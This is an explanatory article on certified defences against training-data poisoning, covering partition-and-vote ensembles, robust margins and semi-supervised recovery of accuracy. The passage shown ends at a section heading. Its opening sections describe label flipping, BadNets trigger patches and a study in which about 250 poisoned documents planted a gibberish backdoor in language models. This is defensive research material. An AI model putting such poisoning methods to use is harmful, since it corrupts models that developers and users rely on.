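# Pseudo-labelling and self-training for recovering accuracy when training data may be poisoned

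## The problem: defences against poisoning cost accuracy

In a training data poisoning attack, someone changes part of a machine learning model's training data to change what the model later predicts. Several defences limit the harm, some with a mathematical guarantee. But they tend to make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, because they discard suspect data or split the data into small pieces and train a separate model on each. Semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together, can recover much of the lost accuracy. It does this mainly with pseudo-labels, which a model or a simple rule assigns to unlabelled examples and training then uses like any other labels.

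The setting is classification. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list, and it learns from examples of inputs paired with labels. Developers gather these examples from the public web, users and paid annotators, and an attacker can poison the data through any of these sources. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists a few documented cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mis-train its spam filter, and someone fed the VirusTotal malware service near-copies of ransomware from one family so that it would misclassify that family. NIST also considers such attacks difficult in practice because they require some control over the training process.

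### What an attacker can change

In label flipping, the attacker changes labels but not inputs, for example by relabelling a picture of a truck as "deer". Deep networks are vulnerable to this because, as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) points out, they have no built-in way to tell correct labels from incorrect ones and will fit both.

A stronger attacker can insert new examples, delete existing ones, or alter the inputs. These attacks can work even when the labels are correct. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, and even if antivirus software then labels it correctly, an attacker who chooses the files carefully can still poison the training data.

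A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted by poisoning, that makes a model output a chosen class when the input contains a trigger. BadNets (2017), which NIST lists as the first attack of this sort, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class, so the classifier learned to associate the patch with that class. Backdoors are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Accuracy on ordinary test images is a poor guide to whether a model has a backdoor, since a good backdoor does nothing until the trigger appears.

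A poisoning attack can succeed with very little poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a trigger phrase that made them produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents sufficed at every size, while 100 did not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. At least for backdoors, it therefore makes more sense to state how much poison a defence can withstand as a number of poisoned items than as a percentage.

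### Discarding data, or splitting it and voting

The obvious defence is to find the poison and remove it before training, which is called sanitisation. One early method, Region of Non-Interest, tests each training example and drops it if adding it lowers accuracy. Others look for outliers or odd clusters. According to NIST, these methods work better when the poison makes up a fairly large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. A filter strict enough to catch subtle poison will also discard good examples, so it does harm even when the data is clean. These methods are also heuristics, and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) points to a record of such defences failing once attackers adapt to them. It gives this as the reason for the growing interest in certificates, which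 are proofs that no attack of a given size can change a given prediction.

The standard way to get such a proof for poisoning comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It has three steps.

1. A fixed rule assigns every training item to one of k disjoint partitions. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after division by k.
2. The defender trains one model, the base classifier, on each partition. Training has to be deterministic, so that the same data always produce the same classifier. In practice this means sorting the examples first and fixing the random seed.
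3. For a new input, each base classifier casts one vote, and the class with the most votes wins. Classes have index numbers, and the lower index wins a tie.

The rule that assigns items to partitions in the first step must depend only on the item itself, or on data the attacker cannot change. If the defender instead assigned images to partitions in turn, one image inserted at the front would shift every later image into a different partition, so a single poisoned item could disturb the whole ensemble. With the pixel-sum rule, an attacker who inserts an image can still choose its partition, but cannot move any other image. An attacker who only flips labels cannot move any images, because the rule ignores labels.

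The same construction does not require images. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to graphs, which are networks of nodes and links whose examples are far from independent of one another. The paper splits up either the labels or the links, and calls the number the vote produces the robust margin.

### The robust margin

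Write n_c for the number of votes that the winning class c receives on a given input, and n_c′ for the votes of some other class c′. The robust margin is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the rival has the lower index, and so would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The outer brackets mean rounding down.

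Suppose the attacker poisons r items, each of which affects one partition. Then at most r partitions change. The others hold the same data, and because training is deterministic, they yield the same base classifiers and the same votes. So at most r votes change. In the worst case, each of these votes moves from the winner to its closest rival, which narrows the gap by two. The winner therefore still wins as long as n_c − r is at least n_c′ + r, plus one if the rival wins ties. Solving for r gives the formula.

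Suppose k = 80 and the winning class has the lower index, so it wins ties. If it leads by 30 votes to 20, with the other 30 scattered over further classes, the margin is (30 − 20)/2 = 5. Five changed votes make the count 25 to 25, and the class still wins on the tie-break, but a sixth could change the result. If it leads by 60 votes to 15, half the gap of 45 rounds down to a margin of 22, and 22 changed votes leave the count at 38 to 37. Even a unanimous vote of 80 to 0 withstands only 40 poisoned items, the maximum of k/2.

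The number of images a margin covers depends on the attack. Levine and Feizi measure general poisoning in insertions and deletions, so altering an image counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one partition and the new version may enter another. A margin of 22 covers 22 inserted images but only 11 altered ones. If the partitioning rule ignores labels, the same margin covers 22 label flips.

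The proof treats each base classifier as a black box. This makes it pessimistic, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues stress, because it assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a classifier's vote, when many classifiers would vote the same way after several flips. But it also lets the defender train the base classifiers in any way, provided that training is deterministic and uses only the classifier's own partition and data that the attacker cannot change. The proof therefore holds unchanged when a base classifier is trained on any number of pseudo-labels generated from its own partition's data.

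### Clean accuracy and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of test examples that the ensemble classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at r is the share that it classifies correctly with a robust margin of at least r. The two are equal at r = 0. As r grows, certified accuracy never rises, and it is zero once r exceeds k/2. If the winning class is correct in both of the votes above, both inputs count towards certified accuracy at 5, only the input with the lopsided vote counts at 6, and neither counts at 23.

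Certified accuracy is deliberately pessimistic. As Levine and Feizi note, it allows the attacker to choose a different set of r items for each test example, whereas a real attacker must use one poisoned data set for all of them. Accuracy under any single attack of that size is therefore at least as high as the certified accuracy, and usually higher.

Clean and certified accuracy both depend on how good the base classifiers are. In the vote of 30 to 20, fewer than half of the 80 classifiers are right, but the ensemble is still right because the wrong votes are spread across several classes. If better training changed the vote to 60 against 15, the prediction would stay the same but its margin would rise from 5 to 22. On other inputs, the same improvement would correct a narrowly wrong prediction. Clean and certified accuracy therefore normally rise together, which is unusual for a defence.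 However, more accurate base classifiers do not always make a more accurate ensemble, because it also matters whether they make the same mistakes. When Levine and Feizi gave every base classifier the same random seed in one comparison on handwritten digits, the individual classifiers were slightly more accurate than with different seeds (59.3% against 57.7%), but the ensemble was less accurate (91.6% against 93.9%).

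Increasing the number of partitions, k, raises the maximum possible margin but leaves each classifier with less data. A guarantee against 250 poisoned items, the number that sufficed for Souly and colleagues, needs at least 500 partitions even if all the votes agree. Training that many large language models is infeasible. Small image classifiers are quick to train, and Levine and Feizi trained each of theirs in well under a minute, but each classifier gets too little data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. Fifty partitions leave 1,000 images for each classifier, and 1,000 partitions leave 50, or about five per class; clean accuracy fell from 70% to 45% between those two settings. Gosch and colleagues saw an even steeper drop on graphs, where labels are scarcer to begin with.

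This is the sense in which the defence costs accuracy. The loss occurs whether or not anybody ever attacks.

### If the data may already contain poison

Researchers normally compute certified accuracy by training the ensemble on a benchmark they assume is clean, counting votes on the test set and reporting the share of predictions that would not change if r training items were poisoned. The theorems also start from a clean data set, and guarantee that the prediction stays the same for every poisoned version within the margin. Someone who has scraped a data set from the web, however, has only the possibly poisoned version.

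The certificate is still useful for suspect data, because its proof doesn't assume that the first data set is the clean one. The proof compares two data sets that differ in at most r items, and either could be the clean one. The owner of suspect data can therefore compute the margin on the data as they are. If the margin is 5, every data set that differs from the suspect data in at most five items gives the same prediction. If the attacker poisoned at most five items, the clean original is one of those data sets, so the prediction is the same as clean data would have produced.

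The owner has to assume a bound on the number of poisoned items, since the vote does not reveal it. An attacker who controls more items than that can produce a wrong answer with a large margin. Poison already in the data can also reduce the margin the owner sees. Suppose that clean data would have given 30 votes against 20, a margin of 5, and that the attacker has used three poisoned items to change three votes. The owner sees 27 against 23, a margin of 2. The prediction is still the clean one, but an owner who wants to allow for three poisoned items cannot prove it. In the worst case, r poisoned items lower the visible margin by r, so the owner can count on a usable certificate only where the clean margin was at least 2r. Published certified accuracy at r correctly describes how the method behaves under attack, but it can be higher than the accuracy a victim of the attack could verify.

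A certificate also does not make a prediction correct. In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, Rosenfeld (2020) writes of a prediction certified by a related method that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". The owner needs test examples with trusted labels to turn margins into an accuracy figure. For an image carrying a backdoor trigger, the certificate guarantees that the ensemble classifies the image, trigger included, as it would have after clean training. Certified accuracy on ordinary test images does not show how often that guarantee holds for triggered ones.

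### Getting more out of unlabelled examples

Semi-supervised learning was developed for training with few labels, which is the situation of a base classifier with five labels per class. It assumes that inputs close together, in the same dense cluster, mostly belong to the same class. Where this holds, unlabelled examples show where the clusters are, and a few labels are enough to identify the class of each. The survey *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) cautions that the assumption does not always hold, and that in some applications the unlabelled data made no difference.

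A developer building a mail filter might have 1,000 messages, of which only 20 are labelled, ten as spam and ten as legitimate. In self-training, the developer trains a classifier on those 20 and runs it on the other 980. Its predictions might exceed a set confidence threshold for 100 of them, for example because they repeat phrases from the labelled spam. The developer adds these 100 to the training set, with the classifier's predictions as pseudo-labels. The next classifier trains on 120 messages and learns new phrases that occur alongside the old ones, so it becomes confident about more messages. The process repeats until no unlabelled messages remain or none exceeds the threshold.

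Self-training adds only the confident predictions to the training set because, as Amini and colleagues explain, labelling everything in the first round would just reproduce the first classifier. The confidence threshold is hard to set. A low threshold admits wrong labels, while a high one relies heavily on confidence scores that a tiny labelled set can easily distort. Some methods instead take a certain share of the predictions, starting with the most confident, and increase that share each round. Training also commonly minimises the average error on the real labels plus γ times the average error on the pseudo-labels. A small γ limits how much harm a bad pseudo-label can do, but it does not remove the main danger, which is that mistakes compound over successive rounds. For example, a classifier that wrongly labels a newsletter as spam trains the next classifier to do so with more confidence.

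Co-training uses a second source of evidence to supply the pseudo-labels. The mail filter could have two classifiers, one that uses only the text of a message and one that uses only the sender and the links. The second may be sure that a message is spam because of where its links lead, even though the wording is new. Its pseudo-label teaches the first classifier the new wording, and then they swap roles. In the original form of the method, each view should be good enough to learn from alone, and the two should not be too closely correlated, since a classifier learns little from another that makes the same mistakes. The survey *Deep Learning Approaches for Medical Imaging Under Varying Degrees of Label Availability* (2025) suggests that co-training may be more stable than self-training on complex images, but that it requires more computing and a careful choice of models. Later work uses the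 term more loosely. For Gosch and colleagues, the second source is a rule that spreads known labels along the links of a graph, rather than a trained model.

### Two kinds of recovery

Papers on this subject often report that pseudo-labels "restore" accuracy, which can mean recovering accuracy lost to poisoning or accuracy lost to the defence. Suppose an ordinary model trained on clean data reaches 90% accuracy. A partition-and-vote ensemble trained on the same data reaches 60%, and pseudo-labels inside each partition raise that to 80%. Since the data contains no poison, the 20-point gain only recovers accuracy that the defence lost by splitting the data.

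Now suppose that an attacker has flipped a fifth of the labels. An ordinary model trained on this data reaches 65% accuracy, and a procedure that removes suspect labels and fills in new ones raises it to 85%. These 20 points repair damage that the attacker did, and they also require different evidence. An experiment on clean data can establish the first sort of recovery, and the vote provides the proof of robustness separately. Recovery from poisoning has to be tested on poisoned data, and without a certificate the result shows only how well the procedure handles the attacks that the experimenters tried.

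A single procedure can try to both remove poison and recover accuracy. Discarding suspect labels removes some poison and some good data, and pseudo-labels can then make up for the lost good data. But if the model that supplies the pseudo-labels has learned from poisoned examples, they can restore the attack along with the clean accuracy.

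## Learning from a handful of labels: co-training and self-training on graphs

Neither co-training nor self-training began as a defence, and none of the experiments below involves an attacker.

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) introduced co-training with the example of finding course home pages among a university's web pages. Each page has two views, the words on the page and the words in links to it. With few labels, each view gives only a weak predictor. For example, the word "handouts" on a page suggests a course page, but many course pages lack it and some other pages contain it.

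### A weak predictor as a noisy teacher

Blum and Mitchell's theorem assumes that the two views are conditionally independent given the label. Among course pages, the words on a page don't help predict the words in the links to it, and the same is true among non-course pages. Under this assumption, a weak predictor on one view and a supply of unlabelled pages are enough to learn an accurate classifier on the other view, provided that classifier belongs to a family that can be learned from randomly corrupted labels.

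Suppose that 220 of 1,000 pages are course pages, that 100 pages contain "handouts", and that 60 of those 100 are course pages. If we use the label "course" for every page that contains "handouts", the labels are poor, since only 60 of the 220 course pages (27%) get the label, and so do 40 of the 780 other pages (5%). But under the independence assumption, the rate within each group is the same whatever links a page has. A learner that sees only the links therefore finds the label about five times as often in one group as in the other, and with enough pages it can tell the groups apart.

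In general, let p be the share of pages that are course pages, c the share that the weak predictor flags, and q the share of flagged pages that are course pages. If α is the error rate on course pages and β the error rate on the others, then

$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \frac{c\,(q-p)}{p\,(1-p)}$$

Learning is possible when this sum is below 1, which only requires q to be larger than p. In the example, the sum is 0.78.

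The argument fails if the errors follow a pattern that also appears in the second view. Suppose the 40 wrongly flagged pages are mostly seminar pages, and the links to them contain the word "seminar". The link-based classifier will then learn that "seminar" indicates a course. More unlabelled pages won't help, since they only make the false pattern clearer.

Blum and Mitchell doubted the assumption, although it looks plausible at first because the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it. If it held, unlabelled pages alone would narrow the candidates down to the right classifier, its exact opposite, and two trivial ones that put every page in the same class, which real data rarely do. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, add that when a model or rule supplies the labels, there is no random noise, because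 the labeller is right on some inputs and wrong on others.

Co-training still worked in Blum and Mitchell's experiment. They had 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, and in each of five runs they gave the classifiers 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the one page it rated most likely to be a course page and the three it rated least likely, and both then trained on the enlarged set. The error rate of the two classifiers combined fell from 11.1% with the 12 labelled pages alone to 5.0%. The page-based classifier's error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link-based classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain so few words.

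Later, *Co-Training and Expansion*, by Balcan, Blum and Yang, replaced independence with the weaker requirement that there are always enough examples on which one classifier is confident and the other is not, so that in each round one can label new examples for the other. This also explains why co-training runs in rounds, since one round would be enough under full independence. Their proof assumes that a confident classifier is never wrong. Without that assumption, their rough calculation suggests that the set of confident examples grows exponentially at first while its accuracy falls slowly. Once the set includes most of the examples that belong in it, its accuracy starts to fall quickly, so it matters when the process stops.

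Lang and colleagues generalise the 1998 result to non-random errors. In their analysis, a student model can correct its teacher if mislabelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours and the student mostly treats neighbours alike. The student then can't reproduce a mistake without also getting the neighbours wrong.

### Classifying the nodes of a graph

In node classification, the examples are the nodes of one graph, and only some of them have labels. The standard test cases are citation networks such as Cora, which has 2,708 scientific papers in seven subject classes, joined by 5,429 citation links. Each paper's features record which words it contains. Training uses the whole graph, including the words and links of the papers the model must classify.

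The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, is the usual model for this task. Each layer replaces a node's features with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' features, and then applies learned weights. With two layers the model is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A}XW^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right)$$

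where X holds the features, Â does the averaging, and the two W matrices are the learned weights. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns each node's outputs into class probabilities.

In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Li, Han and Wu, 2018), a two-layer network trained on the Cora citation network with 20 labels per class reached 80% accuracy with the averaging and 56% without it. Papers in the same field tend to cite one another, so averaging makes their features more alike and the classes easier to separate.

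With two layers, though, a node's output depends only on nodes at most two links away. A Cora paper has about four links, so the output for a labelled paper depends on roughly 16 others. If 0.5% of the papers are labelled, there are 14 labels, two per class, which together reach about 225 papers. Training does not use the words in the other nine-tenths of the graph. Adding layers extends the reach, but Li and colleagues prove that repeated averaging eventually makes all nodes in a connected part of the graph indistinguishable, except for differences due to how many links each has.

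In their experiments on Cora, the two-layer GCN scored 42.6% with only 14 labels, while label propagation, which spreads labels along the links and ignores the words in the papers, scored 56.4%. With 5% of the papers labelled, the GCN scored 79.3% and label propagation 70.2%.

Kipf and Welling's standard set-up also uses 500 additional labels as a validation set, mainly to decide when to stop training. Li and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of learning from few labels. Even with the 500 validation labels, the GCN reached only 50.9% accuracy on Cora when trained on 14 labels.

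### Two ways to add labels

For co-training, Li and colleagues pair the GCN with a random walk that can cross the whole graph. The walk, known as ParWalks, comes from *Learning with Partially Absorbing Random Walks* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2012). At each node, it either stops for good or follows a random link.

1. Compute the matrix P = (L + αΛ)⁻¹. Here L is the graph Laplacian, which has each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every linked pair, and the diagonal matrix Λ controls how readily the walk stops at each node. The entry for nodes i and j measures how likely a walk from i is to end at j.
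2. For each class, add up the columns of P that belong to the labelled nodes of that class. This gives every node a score for the class.
3. Give the t highest-scoring nodes that class as a pseudo-label.
4. Train the GCN on the real labels and the pseudo-labels together.

Li and colleagues set Λ to the identity matrix and α to one millionth. The chance of stopping at a node with d links is then α/(α + d). As Wu and colleagues explain, the walk moves freely inside a tightly linked cluster and is more likely to stop near its edge, where nodes have fewer links, so it tends to end in the cluster where it began. With such a small α, the probabilities within a connected graph are almost equal, but step 3 uses only their order, which still reflects the structure of the graph.

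This is a looser form of co-training than the 1998 version. The walk supplies labels to the GCN once and gets none back. The views also overlap, because the GCN uses the links too. If a group of papers heavily cites work from another subject, the walk may mislabel the whole group, and a model that averages over neighbours can easily learn that mistake. Blum and Mitchell's theorem requires errors to be scattered, so it does not cover this case.

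For self-training, Li and colleagues pseudo-label the t nodes with the GCN's highest softmax scores for each class and continue training from the same weights. Self-training can reach parts of the graph that the walk can't, such as small groups of papers with no links to the rest, because the GCN can recognise them by their words. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) criticises using one confidence threshold per class, because predictions of a class may be reliable in one region of the graph and unreliable in another. Self-training with a fixed quota per class has the same problem.

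To choose t, Li and colleagues estimate how many labels a GCN needs to cover the graph. The estimate η satisfies d^τ · η ≈ n, where d is the average number of links per node, τ the number of layers and n the number of nodes. For Cora this gives about 168 labels, and they use three times that number. In *Mutual Teaching for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zhan and Niu (2020) report the resulting t as 72 per class on Cora, and as 216 and 975 on the study's other two citation networks, CiteSeer and PubMed. At the lowest label rate on Cora, each class therefore has two real labels and 72 pseudo-labels.

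Li and colleagues also combine the two methods in parallel. Union adds every pseudo-label that either the walk or the GCN selects, while Intersection adds only those that both select. In both, the GCN selects its candidates after training only on real labels, so it can't learn from the walk's pseudo-labels first. Gosch and colleagues later ran the two steps in sequence in their defence, replacing ParWalks with label propagation, which takes less compute.

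Intersection yields fewer but more accurate pseudo-labels. Wang (2026), in *Constructing Structured Decision Sources for Consensus-Based Pseudo-Label Learning*, measured this trade-off on the same networks. On Cora, three models built to differ from one another agreed on labels for about 2,474 papers, and 84.3% of those labels were correct. Requiring agreement from three more sources left about 2,209 papers, with 88.2% labelled correctly. Wang stresses that agreement is informative only when the sources make different errors. Better pseudo-labels did not always produce the most accurate final model.

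### What Li, Han and Wu found

For each run, Li and colleagues drew a new random set of labelled papers and tested on 1,000 others. The table gives the mean percentage accuracy over 50 runs, or 10 on PubMed. The GCN column shows results for the version without validation labels.

| Network and label rate | GCN | Label propagation | Co-training | Self-training | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
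| Cora, 0.5% | 42.6 | 56.4 | 56.6 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 49.7 |
| Cora, 5% | 79.3 | 70.2 | 80.8 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 80.2 |
| CiteSeer, 0.5% | 33.4 | 34.8 | 47.3 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 42.9 |
| CiteSeer, 1% | 46.5 | 40.2 | 55.7 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| CiteSeer, 5% | 69.5 | 47.3 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 68.2 | 71.2 |
| PubMed, 0.03% | 46.4 | 61.4 | 62.2 | 51.9 | 58.4 | 52.0 |
| PubMed, 0.3% | 76.6 | 66.8 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 79.2 | 77.6 |

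Co-training did well where label propagation did well. On PubMed, where links predict subject well, it was the best method at the three lowest label rates. On CiteSeer, where links predict subject poorly, self-training beat co-training at every label rate from 1% upwards. From 2% upwards, co-training also did worse than the plain GCN, because the walk's wrong labels lowered accuracy more than its correct ones raised it.

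The gains shrank as the number of real labels increased. With 20 labels per class, self-training and the plain GCN were nearly equal on Cora (80.2% and 80.0%), and self-training was slightly worse on PubMed (76.9% against 78.2%).

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. By 2020, Zhan and Niu had reached 66.9% on Cora with two labels per class by training two GCNs that exchange their confident predictions.

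### A replication that disagrees

Sun, Lin and Zhu (2019), in *Multi-Stage Self-Supervised Learning for Graph Convolutional Networks*, reran the same methods with code adapted from the original and got a different ranking. Self-training beat co-training in all 13 combinations of network and label rate they tested, while co-training had won six of those in the original results. The next table shows how many percentage points each method added to the plain GCN's accuracy at the lowest label rates.

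| Network and label rate | Co-training, Li and colleagues | Co-training, Sun and colleagues | Self-training, Li and colleagues | Self-training, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 0.5% | +14.0 | +3.3 | +11.1 | +6.2 |
| CiteSeer, 0.5% | +13.9 | −2.8 | +9.9 | +6.6 |
| PubMed, 0.03% | +15.8 | +4.4 | +5.5 | +5.2 |

The depth of the GCN is probably part of the explanation. Sun and colleagues chose the best number of layers for each label rate, which was three or four at the rates in the table, whereas Li and colleagues always used two. Sun and colleagues' plain GCN scored 5 to 11 points higher, perhaps because of the extra layers. A deeper GCN already does some of the long-distance spreading that the walk was meant to provide, so the walk adds less. However, choosing the depth takes labelled data, and someone with only 14 labels needs all of them for training.

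Depth can't fully explain why the two papers' results differ. Both used two layers on Cora at label rates of 3% and 4%, but co-training scored slightly above the plain GCN in one and slightly below it in the other. Chance also matters, since Sun and colleagues averaged over only 10 runs. Label propagation has no layers, yet its accuracy differed between the papers by up to 5 points. A gap of a point or two between methods therefore means little by itself, although 13 wins out of 13 are harder to attribute to chance.

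Sun and colleagues propose a method that extends self-training by repeating the selection of pseudo-labels in several stages. It also groups the nodes into 200 clusters by the GCN's internal features, and accepts a pseudo-label only if the node's cluster lies closest to the same class. With 1% of Cora's nodes labelled, ordinary self-training reached 60.4% accuracy. Repeating the selection raised this to 63.7%, and adding the cluster check raised it to 67.2%.

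Self-training looks safer than co-training. In the two papers' main comparisons, it beat the plain GCN in 28 of the 29 combinations of network and label rate, while co-training did so in 16. But co-training produced some of the largest gains, on graphs where links follow the classes closely, and a handful of labels is too few to check whether a new graph is like that. Union, which combines the two methods, scored higher than the weaker one in all 29 cases, so it at least limits the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong method.

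## Sharing unlabelled images across partitions: SS-DPA

Levine and Feizi introduced Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), the partition-and-vote defence, and a semi-supervised version, SS-DPA, in the same paper. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 partitions, the DPA ensemble classifies 45% of test images correctly and the SS-DPA ensemble classifies 89% correctly.

SS-DPA achieves this under a narrower threat model than DPA. It assumes that the attacker can change only labels, whereas DPA also covers an attacker who inserts, deletes or alters images. The assumption is reasonable when the owner takes the photographs and pays strangers to label them, but not when images are scraped from the web with their captions, since the same stranger may supply both.

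If the attacker can't alter the images, only the labels need partitioning. Each base classifier can therefore train on all 50,000 images, but with only the labels in its own partition. With 1,000 partitions, each classifier has 50 labelled images and 49,950 unlabelled ones, which is a standard semi-supervised learning problem.

### Dealing out the labels in sorted order

SS-DPA sorts the images lexicographically by their pixel values and assigns them to the k partitions in turn. Flipping a label doesn't change this order, so each flip affects exactly one base classifier. Inserting images would change the order.

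Sorting the images makes all partitions nearly the same size, which DPA's pixel-sum rule does not. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, or 20 for each of 3,000 partitions. If a rule spread them at random, about 30 partitions would receive ten images or fewer. Small partitions lose more accuracy than large ones gain, since each additional example helps less than the one before. In this setting, Levine and Feizi found that sorting raised the base classifiers' average accuracy from 55.0% to 57.7%. It also raised the median certified robustness, the number of poisoned items at which certified accuracy falls to 50%, from 606 label flips to 645. On CIFAR-10 the choice of rule hardly mattered.

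The proof assumes that no image occurs twice with different labels. If some images do, the owner can treat all labels attached to one image as a single item, so any change to them counts as one flip.

### What the base classifiers may share

The certificate rests on the fact that one poisoned item changes at most one base classifier. Gosch and colleagues state the condition for this in a general form. Let T be the trusted data, which the attacker can't change, and let P₁ to P_k be the partitions of everything else. The rule that assigns an item to a partition may use only T and the item itself. Each base classifier must then be a deterministic function of T and its own partition:

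$$f_i = F_i(T, P_i)$$

In SS-DPA, T is the full set of unlabelled images and P_i is a small set of labels. F_i can use these inputs in any way, such as using the labels in P_i to pseudo-label every image in T.

Sharing pseudo-labels between partitions weakens the certificate and can destroy it. If the first base classifier uses its 50 labels to produce 1,000 confident pseudo-labels, and the defender adds these to every other partition, a single flipped label in the first partition can change every vote. The theorem from Gosch and colleagues accounts for this with a number d, the most partitions that one poisoned item can affect. The prediction withstands r poisoned items as long as d × r is no larger than the robust margin. In a vote among 80 classifiers with a margin of 22, d is 1 without sharing, and the vote withstands 22 flips. If each classifier passes pseudo-labels to one other, d is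 2 and the vote withstands 11. If each passes them to all the others, d is 80 and the vote withstands none. Repeated exchange makes this worse, because a classifier that has received pseudo-labels can pass on their influence in the next round, so ordinary co-training between base classifiers would soon destroy the certificate.

A less obvious leak between partitions occurs if the defender picks the confidence threshold that gives the best accuracy on all the labels, or first discards labels that look wrong compared with the rest of the data set. Every classifier then depends on every label. The code that Levine and Feizi built on had a similar dependence, because it rescaled images with constants computed from the whole training set even when it trained on a small part of it. In DPA, one inserted image could have changed those constants for every classifier, so Levine and Feizi computed them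 separately for each partition. The shared constants would have been harmless in SS-DPA, where they depend only on trusted images.

### Learning the features once

The isolation condition would allow a complete semi-supervised training run in every partition, but this would take a lot of computation. Many of the best methods use labelled and unlabelled images together throughout training, so with 1,000 partitions the defender would have to run such a method 1,000 times on all 50,000 images. DPA avoids this problem because each base classifier processes only a thousandth of the data.

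Levine and Feizi instead divided the training into two stages. They first trained a single network, only once, to learn features from the unlabelled images. They then trained a separate classifier for each partition on those features, using that partition's labels. The first stage uses no labels, so its output counts as trusted data and every classifier can share it.

SS-DPA uses RotNet for MNIST, which rotates images by multiples of 90 degrees and trains a network to recognise the rotation. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of 39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes, it uses SimCLR. SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains a network to produce similar features for the two copies and different features for different images. The base classifiers trained on the SimCLR features are linear. With 1,000 partitions, each classifier took about 20 seconds to train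 on one graphics processor.

SS-DPA is therefore related to self-training but isn't an instance of it, because no classifier assigns classes to unlabelled images or retrains on its own predictions. (RotNet does label the images, but with rotations rather than classes.) Both approaches assume that images of the same class lie close together, in SS-DPA's case after the network has converted them into features. SS-DPA avoids the main danger of self-training, since a wrong label can't influence the features and so errors from it can't compound over successive rounds. But the features also can't adapt to the classes. If the unlabelled images don't reveal a distinction that matters for the task, a linear classifier with 50 labels is unlikely to find it.

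### How much accuracy SS-DPA recovered

Each pair of figures in the table lists DPA first and SS-DPA second. Levine and Feizi ran SS-DPA but not DPA on traffic signs with 200 and 400 partitions.

| Data set and k | Labels per partition | Clean accuracy (%) | Base classifier accuracy (%) | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 1,000 | 70.16 / 90.89 | 56.39 / 89.06 | 9 / 25 |
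| CIFAR-10, 250 | 200 | 55.65 / 90.33 | 35.17 / 86.25 | 5 / 124 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 50 | 44.52 / 89.02 | 23.20 / 75.83 | none / 392 |
| MNIST, 1,200 | 50 | 95.85 / 95.62 | 76.97 / 80.77 | 448 / 485 |
| MNIST, 3,000 | 20 | 93.36 / 93.90 | 49.54 / 57.65 | 509 / 645 |
| GTSRB, 50 | 784 | 89.20 / 97.09 | 73.94 / 96.35 | 20 / 25 |
| GTSRB, 100 | 392 | 55.90 / 96.76 | 35.64 / 94.96 | 4 / 50 |
| GTSRB, 200 | 196 | – / 96.34 | – / 91.54 | – / 99 |
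| GTSRB, 400 | 98 | – / 95.80 | – / 83.60 | – / 176 |

The last column counts inserted or deleted images for DPA but only flipped labels for SS-DPA. DPA's figures also hold for label flips, because its pixel-sum rule ignores labels. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, for example, DPA certifies the median image against nine insertions or deletions and also against nine label flips. SS-DPA raised the median number of certified label flips from 9 to 25, but it certifies nothing against even one inserted image.

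On CIFAR-10, going from 50 partitions to 1,000 lowered DPA's clean accuracy by 26 points and SS-DPA's by less than two. With SS-DPA, the defender can therefore use many more partitions to get larger margins. With 50 partitions, SS-DPA's median of 25 is already the maximum of k/2, so better classifiers could not raise it further. With 1,000 partitions, its median is 392 out of a possible 500, while DPA has no median because it classifies fewer than half of the images correctly. The training data contained no poison, so everything SS-DPA recovered had been lost to the defence itself.

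Unlabelled images are probably not the only reason for the improvement. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, DPA trained one type of network from scratch in each partition, while SS-DPA used a different network for the features and a linear classifier on top. A large network trained on 50 photographs is a weak baseline. Preprocessing also affects accuracy. On GTSRB with 50 partitions, evening out image contrast raised DPA's clean accuracy from 89.2% to 91.8% without any unlabelled data. The two methods used the same network design only on MNIST, where clean accuracy barely changed. With 1,200 partitions it fell slightly, although the individual classifiers improved by nearly four points. This may be because classifiers with shared features make more of the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct.

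The certificates in the table are black-box ones, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues have since obtained tighter certificates for ensembles built on the same features.

### The earlier defence: smoothing over random labels

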